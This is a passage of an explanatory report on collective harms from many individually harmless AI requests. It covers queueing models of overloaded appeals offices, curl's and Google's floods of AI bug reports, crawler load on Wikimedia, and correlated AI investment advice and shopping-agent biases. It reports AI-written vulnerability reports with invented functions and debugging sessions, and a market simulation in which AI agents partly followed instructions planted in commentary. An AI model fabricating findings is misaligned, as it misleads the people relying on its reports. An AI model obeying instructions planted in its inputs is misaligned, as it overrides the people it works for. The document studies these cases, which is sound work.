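# Detecting collective harms built from many individually harmless requests to AI systems

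## How harmless requests add up to harm

Aggregate harm arises from many requests to AI systems combined, none of which is harmful enough alone to justify refusing it. Providers, the companies that run AI models and receive users' requests, usually guard against misuse by checking requests one at a time. Such a check blocks a request for help building a bomb and rightly allows one for help with a letter to the tax office. But if enough people send such letters in the same month, the tax office may stop answering on time, even though each request was reasonable.

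Public services already report surges of this kind. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases across 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a rise in the number or complexity of requests to AI use. They started from 2,288 candidate services, and fewer than one in twenty qualified. Because the cases rest on these attributions, they cannot show how much of any surge AI caused. In almost all the cases, a language model wrote the text and a person did the rest by hand.

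### Splitting, campaigns and uncoordinated use

Checking requests one at a time can miss harm in three ways. One person may split a harmful task into parts so that no part reveals the purpose. One operator may use many accounts to run a coordinated campaign. The third way is uncoordinated use, the subject here, in which people who do not know of each other and share no plan may each ask for something ordinary, but the requests together cause harm.

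Someone is responsible for both splitting and campaigns, so a provider that links the parts or the accounts can warn or ban that person. Most existing tools look for such a culprit. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published in February 2025 by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues on Anthropic's safeguards team, describes a typical system. The researchers had a language model summarize each interaction and then summarize the summaries, to catch use that is harmful only in aggregate, such as click farms. They usually grouped interactions by individual user, and human reviewers acted against users whose violations they confirmed. This procedure would find only innocent users if it were applied to uncoordinated use.

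Some cases are hard to classify. Schmitz and colleagues give the example of claims management companies, which use templates to file compensation claims in bulk and keep a share of the proceeds. Such a company has a plan, but its clients may not know each other and may have valid claims.

### An invented appeals office

The running example is an invented appeals office. It receives 1,000 letters a week from people contesting decisions about their benefits, and its staff can handle 1,100. Then an AI assistant makes these letters easy to write, so people who used to give up now appeal, and the office receives 1,200 a week. Every letter is legitimate and useful to its sender, and nobody organized the increase.

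The office's capacity, meaning the amount of use it can absorb in a given period before it degrades, is 1,100 letters a week. At 1,050 letters, the staff are busier but still answer everyone within the week. At 1,200, the backlog grows by 100 letters a week. After a year it reaches 5,200 letters, nearly five weeks' work, and it keeps growing even though demand has stayed at 1,200.

The office can also fall behind if it receives the same number of letters but they are longer. If AI-written letters take 20% longer to read, the same staff can handle only about 917 a week, fewer than arrive.

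The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, dealt with 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% on the year before, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). The Ombudsman's office attributed the rise partly to AI tools that suggest it to people looking for help. Whatever the cause of the extra cases, a fairly small shortfall in capacity can make a backlog grow sharply. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research body, estimates in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* that to offset the rise in their backlogs since 2021–22, UK tribunals would have needed around 13% more capacity for social security cases, 21% more for special educational needs and 35% more for immigration and asylum.

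Other aggregate harms have no threshold and grow in proportion to use. Every page that an AI agent fetches from a small website uses a little of the owner's bandwidth, whether it is the first page or the thousandth. Halving the use halves the harm, and a provider can start adding up the harm from the first request. When there is a threshold, a month without delays is poor evidence that the next will be the same, because the first hundred extra letters cause no delay and the second hundred cause a queue that never clears. Many cases combine both kinds of harm. Each letter takes up the office's staff time from the start, but it delays other appellants only once the office is at capacity.

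### Who pays for the extra letter

Economists call a harm a negative externality when it falls on people other than the person who caused it. These harms tend to affect shared resources, such as reviewers' time, a website's bandwidth or readers' trust.

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gives the classic example, a pasture open to all, which it takes from an 1833 pamphlet. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it, a gain of nearly +1. The animal also adds to the overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so its owner bears only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman therefore gains by adding an animal, and then another. This may work for centuries while the herds stay well below what the land can carry. Once the land is full, the group loses more from each extra animal than its owner gains, but the owner still benefits from adding it. Hardin thought ruin was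 inevitable in an open commons, though Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that manage their own commons later qualified that conclusion.

The same logic applies to the letters. If the office handles 1,100 letters in a 40-hour week, it spends a little over two minutes on each. Once there is a queue, each extra letter delays everyone behind it by that long. Its sender gets the whole benefit of the appeal, while the about 62,000 people who send letters over the following year wait, in total, more than 2,200 hours longer.

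Several writers have applied this idea to AI. According to *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026), software contributors benefit from code that takes little effort to generate, but they use up the limited time of the people who must review it. The maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl had this problem with AI-written bug reports. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models a market for creative work in which each producer ignores how much its own output makes searching harder for everyone. Buyers and sellers can end up worse off even if nobody infringes any copyright. The model sets the harm from congestion at β ln(1 + ηD), where D is the volume of AI output and β and η determine how strong the effect is. This harm rises steeply at first and then more slowly, whereas bandwidth costs rise in a straight line and the harm in the appeals queue starts suddenly. The shape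 of the curve is an assumption, and real congestion may follow a different one.

### Why checking each request fails

Hardin wrote that "the morality of an act cannot be determined from a photograph." An onlooker who sees a man set fire to grassland cannot tell whether he is harming anyone without knowing the whole system in which he acts. A per-request classifier, a program that scores one request or reply at a time for harmfulness, has the same limitation. Suppose that the 900th and 1,150th requests for a letter in one week have the same wording. The classifier scores only the wording, so both get the same score, and any rule that stops one also stops the other. The requests differ only in the number of letters that came before, and neither request contains that number, so a larger model or better training data would not help.

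A provider could refuse at random instead. To bring 1,200 letters down to 1,100, it would have to turn away one sender in twelve, even though their cases were as good as everyone else's. Some of these people would write by hand or use another provider's assistant, so the office would be little better off. Those who gave up would probably be the people who struggle to write a letter without help. The trade publication Local Government Lawyer says that having to complain to public bodies in writing has been a barrier, and that AI help can improve access to justice even as it strains bodies legally required to consider what they receive.

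It is also doubtful that 1,000 letters a week was ever the right number. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments tolerate, or even deliberately maintain, burdensome procedures that keep people from claiming. In *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, Tomlinson and Meers (2026) warn against treating AI-driven caseloads as separate from the justice system's persistent access problems, which may be causing them. On that view, some of the extra 200 letters are appeals that people should have been able to make all along.

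### Whose harm, and whose fault

The legal scholar Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. An appellant who loses their home while their letter waits in the queue suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group, here everyone in the queue. Societal harm sets back an interest that society holds beyond that sum. Here, that might be the interest in living under a state whose decisions people can challenge, which matters even to those who never appeal. Aggregate harm can fall into any of these categories because the term describes how a harm comes about, not who bears it.

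Legal systems handle individual harm best. Smuha notes that people who have lost very little will seldom pay for a legal challenge, so harmful practices can continue unopposed. Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade, finds a similar gap in EU rules, which focus on illegality, individual harm and clear causes and so miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) see a risk that AI safety work will also miss cumulative effects when it concentrates on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents.

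The definition of harm raises a more basic problem. Smuha follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest, and it is hard to identify a wrong if each letter was acceptable to send.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a case of this problem. In the "bad old days", each of a thousand torturers had one victim and turned a switch a thousand times. No single turn made a difference the victim could notice, but together the turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit holds that these Harmless Torturers act just as wrongly as they used to. He believes that a pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer inflicts a great deal of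 suffering in tiny portions. Because many people reject that idea, he prefers to argue that the torturers act wrongly because each knowingly belongs to a group that together inflicts great suffering.

However, belonging to a group may be too weak a reason. *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) repeats an example from the philosopher Julia Nefsky. Three people want to feed two starving hikers from a vending machine that sells granola bars at $4 and gives no change. One has a $5 bill, one has a $10 bill and one has only a quarter. The third person could join in, but the quarter would buy nothing, and it seems to matter very little whether it goes into the machine.

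Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to assess each act without reference to the group, using the act's expected effect, which is the size of a possible effect multiplied by its probability. If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. A customer who cannot tell which purchase that will be has a 1/25 chance of causing the suffering of 25 chickens. The expected harm is the suffering of one chicken, the same as if the butcher replaced every bird singly. More generally, if n people together cause harm B and good g, each act has an expected harm of B/n and a benefit of g/n, so each does more harm than good in expectation when B is larger than g.

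Kagan thinks the same rule applies to the torturers. If a victim were asked "Are you in pain?" at each setting, the answer would be no with all the switches off and yes with all thousand on. The answer must therefore change between two neighboring settings, so a single switch must make a difference the victim can feel. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, denies that there is always such a trigger.

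*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) raises a more practical objection. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. Because this threshold exists, reasoning like Kagan's suggests that buying one shirt should cause about one more to be made. But a customer who knows Richard's sales figures knows there is practically no chance of buying the 18,001st shirt, so the expected effect of buying one is close to zero. When a system is known to have enough slack, the expected effect of one act is far smaller than the average effect of many.

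The appeals office that receives 1,000 letters a week is in Richard's position. It can handle 100 more, so one extra letter will almost certainly delay nobody, though 200 would. At 1,200 letters a week, the office has no spare capacity, and every letter makes the people behind it wait two minutes longer. Kagan can accept much of this, since he grants that a customer who knows the day's exact sales in advance may know that buying one more chicken makes no difference. The remaining dispute is about how often people know enough about the spare capacity to rely on it.

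People who write to the appeals office hardly ever know how many others have written, and they cannot find out whether their letter is the 900th or the 1,150th. Parfit's principle therefore does not condemn them as it does the torturers, because it applies only to members of a group who know the facts and believe that enough others will act the same way. It is also not obvious that B exceeds g in their case, because every wrong decision corrected on appeal counts toward g. The provider receives requests from thousands of these people and can count them, so it is better placed to know how many letters are being sent.

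## Measuring the load on shared services

To predict an overload, a provider needs to compare the number of requests aimed at a recipient with the number that recipient can handle. The appeals office can handle 1,100 letters a week. The number of letters it will receive is harder to establish, because the provider sees conversations rather than the letters people send.

### What to count

Suppose 700 conversations a week with one provider's assistant are about letters to the office, but only 500 letters result, because some people start over and others never send what they wrote. The office gets another 500 letters from people who write by hand or use a different assistant, and the provider cannot see these. If the office shares its weekly intake, the provider can compare it with its own count of conversations. If intake tends to rise by five letters whenever the provider's count rises by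 seven, then about five in seven conversations probably end in a letter. The estimate will be wrong if something else changes both numbers. For example, a cut in benefits would make more people appeal with and without AI, and the provider would then credit its assistant with letters that people wrote by hand.

The provider also has to identify the recipient. Many requests name one, but others mention only a type, such as a tax office or the maintainers of a software project. Totals by type can hide an overload. For example, if ten offices can each handle 1,100 letters a week, an office that receives 1,200 falls behind even when the total is 9,900, below their combined capacity of 11,000. Spare time at the other nine offices does not reduce its backlog.

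Hours of work are a better unit of load than letters, because longer letters can overload the staff even if the number of letters doesn't rise. The load is the number of letters times the minutes each one takes, divided by the minutes the staff have. For example, 1,000 letters of average length take up 91% of the staff's time. A provider that sees its letters getting longer should raise its estimate of the load even if the count stays the same.

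Capacity is the hardest number for an outsider to obtain. An office that keeps up closes as many cases as it receives, however many more it could handle, so its published figures do not show its limit until a backlog forms. If 1,200 letters arrive and the backlog grows by 100, the staff must be closing 1,100. By then it is too late for a warning, so the provider has to ask the office for its capacity in advance. Annual statistics, such as the European Ombudsman's count of complaints for the whole of 2025, are even less useful for this purpose.

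### Waiting times near capacity

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows what would happen at an office that can handle 1,100 letters a week if the number it receives rose from 1,000 to 1,090. In the simplest model, letters arrive at random at an average rate of λ a week. The office deals with them one at a time, in order, and the time each takes varies at random around an average of 1/μ weeks, where μ is the office's weekly capacity. Random arrivals sometimes bunch together, so a queue forms now and then even though the staff have time to spare overall.

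Let W be the mean time from a letter's arrival to its answer, and L the mean number of letters in the office. A new letter has L others ahead of it on average and then needs handling itself, so W = (L + 1)/μ. (In this model, a half-finished letter takes as long to finish, on average, as a fresh one.) An average of λW new letters arrive during a time W, and in a stable queue this equals the mean number present, so L = λW. Substituting this into the first equation gives W = 1/(μ − λ).

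| Letters a week | Share of capacity | Mean time to an answer | Mean number in the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% | 24 minutes | 10 |
| 1,050 | 95% | 48 minutes | 21 |
| 1,090 | 99% | 4 hours | 109 |
| 1,099 | 99.9% | 40 hours, a full working week | 1,099 |

The first 90 extra letters make the mean time ten times as long, and the next nine multiply it by ten again. At 1,100 letters the mean time has no stable value, and above that the backlog grows without limit.

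Real offices take far longer than 24 minutes because letters wait for signatures, files and other departments, so the ratios matter more than the hours. Irregular demand also lengthens waits. John Kingman's 1961 approximation multiplies the waiting time by (c² + s²)/2, where c² measures how irregular the arrivals are and s² how irregular the handling times are. Both equal 1 in the simple model. If news stories about appeals make the letters arrive in bunches and c² rises to 3, the average wait doubles, even though the office receives no more letters.

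A provider that waits for delays before raising a warning will be too late. Suppose that demand grows by 2% a week from 1,000 letters. It passes 1,050 after about two and a half weeks, 1,090 after a little over four, and the office's capacity of 1,100 before the end of the fifth. A rate of 1,090 would eventually make the wait ten times as long, but demand reaches that level only about three days before it exceeds capacity. The staff may not notice even then, because the formula gives a long-run average and a queue this close to capacity takes many weeks to reach it.

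The number of arrivals gives earlier notice. To choose a warning level, the provider can work backward from the time a remedy takes. If the office needs 12 weeks to hire and train staff and demand grows by 2% a week, the warning has to come at about 867 letters a week, because 867 × 1.02¹² is roughly 1,100. An office that already receives 1,000 can no longer hire in time. If demand grows by only 0.5% a week, the warning can wait until about 1,036. Weekly counts also vary by chance, so the provider needs to test statistically whether the growth is real.

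A late warning is harmful because backlogs shrink slowly. If staff can handle 1,100 letters a week and 1,200 arrive, 5,200 letters will be waiting after a year. If demand then falls back to 1,000 a week, the staff can reduce the backlog by only 100 a week and need another year to catch up. If it falls only to 1,050, they need two years.

### The case of curl

Few recipients publish figures as detailed as those of curl, which runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes regularly about the reports it receives of vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). Anyone can send a report, and maintainers have to check each one. In an earlier post, Stenberg said the security team had seven people and received three or four reports a week.

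curl used to run a bug bounty, a program that pays people who find vulnerabilities. During 2025 it filled up with AI-written reports that looked convincing and were worthless. In an example from Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen and the debugging session was invented. In one week that December, according to Stenberg's weekly email of December 20, 2025, twelve reports came in through HackerOne, the platform that handled them, and the team confirmed none.

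The project stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026, to remove what Stenberg called the incentives for "submitting made up lies." It also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where developers share code. On February 12, Stenberg wrote in an email that fewer reports were arriving, but that this might be a temporary effect of the move. On March 1 the project went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

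The worthless reports had nearly stopped by then, but the total kept rising. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the rate at about double that of 2025, which was already more than double that of previous years. The team confirmed 15–16% of the reports as vulnerabilities, a share equal to or slightly above that of 2024, and many of the rest pointed to ordinary bugs. By mid-April a report arrived every 20 hours on average. Stenberg wrote on April 18 that the team now suffered "under a massive load of good reports" instead.

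Almost every report showed signs of AI use, and the curl team began to receive detailed duplicates. In his slides, Stenberg attributes these to several people running the same tools. The reporters don't seem to have coordinated. Each had found something that seemed worth reporting, and curl had asked for reports.

*The pressure* (2026), also by Stenberg, describes the effect on the maintainers. Reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, and the team had to handle them about as fast as they came in to keep the backlog from growing. Stenberg, who already worked 50-hour weeks, spent almost every day on them and thought about cutting back. His wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time. In June the number of confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting the next release rose from 13 to 18 in a week.

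The project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3. Within days the maintainers felt relieved and returned to work they had neglected. Stenberg judged the break a success, but thought reports might have piled up in the meantime. Shortly before a release in early September, the team had to stop assessing reports again, and afterwards it faced what Stenberg called an "extensive queue" in a September 5 email.

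Since October 26, the project has asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg acknowledged that each report takes as much work as before, but hoped that more people would share that work. In queueing terms, the closure in July reduced arrivals for a month, while the new policy is meant to raise capacity.

### Why quality filters do not cure an overload

Filtering out bad reports may not be enough to protect a team from overload. The trouble at curl got worse after most of the bad reports had stopped, partly because good reports take longer to handle. According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes the team hours to days, and better ones take more time. The maintainers have to verify the claim, judge its seriousness, find out when the flaw entered the code and write a public explanation. At 8.4 reports a week, the work would take 17 hours a week if each report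 took two hours, and 67 if each took a full eight-hour day. A rise in quality can therefore overload a team even if the number of reports stays the same.

Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl project received 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email in November. They came from Anthropic's service for scanning open-source software, which curl had signed up for. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was wrong. A perfect filter against false reports would have removed only those last four, leaving 41 reports of real problems. The team had yet to fix eleven of these when Stenberg wrote.

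At April's rate, 45 reports were more than five weeks' worth. Stenberg entered them into the project's tracker over several days to ease the load on colleagues. The sender could have spaced them out instead, since a provider that runs its own scanner knows how many reports it is about to send to one recipient.

The confirmation rate can also mislead. Only 11% of the reports in this batch turned out to be vulnerabilities, below the average for the year, but the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability. Someone who tracked only the rate could mistake the stricter standard for a drop in the quality of reports.

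curl also could not ignore the minor reports. Stenberg explained that if a project refuses to register a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal to the international system that catalogs them, and someone else will register it. Refusing everything that AI finds would be more dangerous. In September the same Anthropic service found a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, and curl brought its next release forward to fix it. Reports like this help everyone who runs the software, so the number of reports measures the load on the maintainers, not the harm.

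The imbalance is partly financial. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security of an AI scan of a large business application that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking the findings would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, before anyone fixed anything. Contrast Security sells security software and has an interest in the comparison, but even if checking took a tenth of that time, it would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

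### Google's pause and the wider pattern

Google still receives mostly bad reports. Its program for rewarding people who report flaws in its open-source software pays $100 to $31,337, according to Poireault's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026). In March 2026 Google warned of a massive surge in AI-generated reports, as Keverenge recalls in *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (2026), and the program began requiring stronger proof. Many reports described attacks that would not work or bugs that hardly mattered, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026).

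The stricter rule was not enough, and on October 1 the program stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its products. Google blamed a sharp rise in automated submissions and said the vast majority were invalid (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). The pause does not cover reports about the supply chain (the steps by which software is built and distributed), and Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The Internet Bug Bounty, which many projects share, also stopped taking new reports, according to SecurityWeek.

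Google and curl both had to stop accepting reports for a time, Google under mostly invalid reports and curl under mostly good ones. Google pays for reports and curl no longer does, but this comparison does not establish that payment attracts bad reports. AI tools improved in the same months that curl dropped its rewards, and the two recipients differ in many other ways.

A survey by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, suggests that the problem extends beyond security reports. *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* (2026) reports that 59% of maintainers, and 69% in large projects, said contributions had grown since the rise of generative AI. Maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests (proposed code changes) were low-quality AI output, and 31% in large projects. Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development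 in the Generative AI Era* reports that in projects with more than 50 contributors, 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer, and burnout had replaced code quality as the main worry. The survey had only 234 respondents, according to Zorz's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026).

Even so, the estimates give a rough idea of how much a filter could help. Suppose a project used to receive 100 pull requests a month, all worth reading, and now receives 160, of which a quarter are worthless. A perfect filter would remove 40 and leave 120, still a fifth more than before. In general, if a quarter of submissions are worthless, a filter can restore the old workload only if volume has grown by no more than a third. Zorz's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from six authors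 writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. They accept that AI-written code may improve, but say a person still has to assess the added volume.

Reviewers can use AI too, which may raise their capacity. Respondents who use it said that it cut their review time by more than 40%. A reviewer who needs 40% less time for each change can review two-thirds more changes, enough to keep up with considerable growth. This is hard to reconcile with the longer reviews that large projects report, though the savings shrink on harder tasks, which may explain part of the gap. A provider should not assume that last year's capacity figure still holds.

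### Many senders or a few

Research funders have faced the same pressure. In a July 2025 notice, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported that some researchers had submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round, and warned that AI tools could make this easier. From September 25, 2025, it limited each lead researcher to six applications per calendar year.

A cap like this affects only people who would otherwise send seven or more. If 30 researchers submit 40 applications each, it cuts their total from 1,200 to 180. It would not reduce the load on the appeals office, where 1,200 people send one letter each. A provider should therefore count the different people making requests to a recipient as well as the requests themselves. A limit per person can end a surge that comes mostly from a few heavy users, but if thousands of people each ask once, only a measure that applies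 to all of them will reduce the load.

### Pages fetched from websites

AI systems can also put load on a website when no user sends it anything directly. An assistant may fetch several pages to answer a user's question, so this traffic rises and falls with users' requests and fits the pattern of aggregate harm. Providers also run crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk, to collect text and images for training. Crawler traffic does not fit the pattern. The provider alone decides how fast a crawler works and can slow it down without refusing any user.

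Site owners can count training crawls and fetches made for users separately if the programs identify themselves. OpenAI, for example, uses the name GPTBot when collecting training data and ChatGPT-User when fetching pages for a user. The provider can count more accurately because its own logs record every page it fetched and why. It doesn't have to guess how many conversations led to a visit, as it does with letters.

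Some pages cost much more to deliver than others, so a page count alone is an incomplete measure of load. According to *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (April 2025), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, keeps copies of popular pages in data centers close to readers but has to fetch rarely read pages from its main data centers at greater expense. People mostly read popular pages, while crawlers go through everything. Automated programs accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, which implies that a program's page view was about three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's. Fetches on behalf of users probably resemble human reading more closely than training crawls do and cost less per page, but the Foundation's figures do not separate the two.

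The Foundation also reported that the bandwidth it used for images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. Such growth reduces the spare capacity a site keeps for surges. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long debate video at the same time, and network traffic doubled. Some of Wikimedia's internet connections were full for about an hour. The site could normally have handled the spike, but crawlers had already raised everyday traffic.

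Site owners' traffic counts can be wrong when programs pose as people. In 2025 the Foundation noticed unusually high traffic that seemed to come from human readers, mostly in Brazil. It improved its detection methods and found that much of the traffic in May and June came from programs built to avoid detection. After the correction, human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. A provider that uses a website's figures to set its baseline, the level of use it expects when nothing unusual is happening, would inherit such errors.

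## Measuring distortion of markets

Counting requests is enough to predict the load on an office or a website, but not the effect on a market. A million people asking an AI assistant for investment advice can move a price if the answers favor similar trades, whereas their purchases and sales mostly cancel out if they make different decisions.

A model that answers many people can distort a market in three ways. Its users may make the same mistake at the same time. It may send most buyers to a few sellers when others are just as good. And if competing sellers all ask it what to charge, their prices may settle above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers.

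### How many decisions are independent

Suppose that each of n users makes a decision with some error, such as buying more shares than is wise. Let σ² be the variance of one user's error, which measures how large it tends to be, and let r be the average correlation between the errors of two users. If the errors have nothing to do with each other, r is 0. If everyone makes the same error, r is 1. The average error of all n users then has a variance of (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r), whereas for independent users it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent decisions:

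n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a million users and r = 0.05, this is 1,000,000 / 50,001, or about 20. With only a hundred users, it is about 17. The number never exceeds 1/r, which is 20 here, however many users join.

In the simplest case, r = 0.05 means that 5% of the variance in users' errors comes from something they share, such as the model's advice, and 95% from their own circumstances. In a large group, the individual parts largely cancel out, leaving the shared part. If a million people each independently buy or sell one share at random, purchases and sales typically differ by about 1,000 shares. At r = 0.05, they typically differ by about 224,000. The effect on the price depends on how much of the stock normally trades. An imbalance of 224,000 shares would overwhelm a stock that trades 100,000 a day but would hardly affect one that trades 50 million.

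A correlation of 0.05 between answers is too weak to spot by reading conversations. If "buy" and "sell" are equally common overall, the correlation is r = 2a − 1, where a is the share of pairs of answers that agree. A correlation of 0.05 therefore means that 52.5% of pairs agree, compared with 50% for unrelated answers.

Correlations between models can be much higher. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. In calm markets, when all three gave a buy or sell call on the same stock, 97% of the calls were unanimous buys. Their errors correlated at 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96), or 1.03, independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters. The comparison excludes days when any model advised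 holding the stock, so it misses some disagreement. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.68 by the same formula.

Neither figure is an estimate of r for a provider's users. They own different things, ask different questions and may ignore the advice.

### When agreement does harm

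Agreement can also help a market, because traders who all recognize that a stock is too cheap push its price up to the right level faster. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. As AI agents replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random, the price stayed closer to the true value.

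The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When only AI agents traded, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral commentary to 68% for a Gemini model and 54% and 42% for two Claude models. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily they follow planted instructions.

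Copies of the same model can make different decisions. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a research bulletin of the European Central Bank (ECB), reports simulations of investors who could pull their money out of a fund. Simple programs that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund was sound. Language models never withdrew from a sound fund. When the fund's condition was middling, identical models with identical instructions formed different expectations about what the others would do, and only some withdrew. A provider therefore has to measure r rather than infer it from the fact that one model answered everyone.

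Using several different models does not guarantee varied orders. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, ran simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families. Adding one favorable and one unfavorable opinion to the same corporate news changed which families traded. To measure how varied a market's orders are, a provider should look at the users who act on advice, since many who receive it may do nothing.

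Herding, in the strict sense, means ignoring one's own information to follow the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models. The models relied more on their private information than human subjects had. This is reassuring about agents that watch each other, but less so about a shared assistant, whose users can make the same trade without knowing what anyone else is doing.

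### Evidence from real markets

The best evidence from real trading comes from times when ChatGPT stopped working. These outages resemble an experiment because a failure at OpenAI usually has nothing to do with the stock market. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) reports that investors' opinions about the same stock diverged more during outages. A measure of coordination across the market's stocks was 0.114 during outages and 0.170 in comparison periods. The evidence that similar opinions led to similar trades is weaker, because only one of two measures of small investors' orders changed significantly. The paper interprets the synchronized trading as a shared overreaction, which would distort prices.

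*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, another outage study, suggests the opposite. It finds that prices took in information more slowly while ChatGPT was down, which suggests that the assistant helped on balance. In the paper's model, wider use improves the market at first, then harms it as correlated errors build up. Both studies may be right, since an assistant can spread accurate information and shared mistakes at the same time. Neither study shows that a particular assistant's advice moved a particular price.

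A provider could run a better version of these studies because it knows to the minute when its service failed and which stocks people had been asking about. It could check whether trading in those stocks changed more during the outage than trading in other stocks. Some users will have switched to another assistant, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

Central banks are watching for this danger. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) wrote on behalf of the Bank of England that financial firms did not yet seem to use advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly. The Bank is working with foreign counterparts on simulations of when AI traders might herd. According to Finance Magnates' *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance*, the ECB has warned that many institutions choosing investments with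 AI from a few providers could systematically distort supply and demand. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports on an ECB paper of November 2026, which adds that firms can share risks through a common provider even when they use its AI for different tasks.

Researchers already measure herding with statistics such as the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure. It compares the share of traders who buy a given stock with the share who buy across all stocks, and subtracts the difference that chance alone would produce. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, found no study that applied such measures to agents trading in live markets.

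### Demand that concentrates on a few sellers

Shopping assistants can distort a market even if no two trades happen at the same moment. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store to see what AI agents buy. It sold eight kinds of products, from toothpaste to washing machines, with eight real Amazon listings for each. An agent saw all eight listings for a product on one page, in random order, and had to choose one that would suit a typical person.

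Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25%. Some stapler brands got no purchases from any agent. Providers have since replaced these models. Real customers also usually say what they want, which should spread purchases more widely. But many people just ask for a good stapler, and the choice then depends on the model's own preference.

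Some of these preferences had nothing to do with the product. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose an item 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, it chose the same item about five times as often in one of the middle positions of the top row. An "Overall Pick" badge raised an item's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the top row instead of the bottom one, and sales moved between products although no seller had changed anything.

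Sellers can learn to exploit such preferences. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The rewrite made no significant difference in three-quarters of cases, but in the rest the product gained substantial market share, up to 23.6 percentage points. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that exploit shopping agents' biases and together harm consumers, again without an agreement. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, lets researchers study buyers and sellers at once. Its agents search, ask questions, negotiate and pay on behalf of invented customers and businesses.

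A provider can summarize such concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, which economists use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. To calculate it, take each seller's share in percent, square it and add the squares. Suppose that an assistant recommends eight sellers of fitness watches in these proportions:

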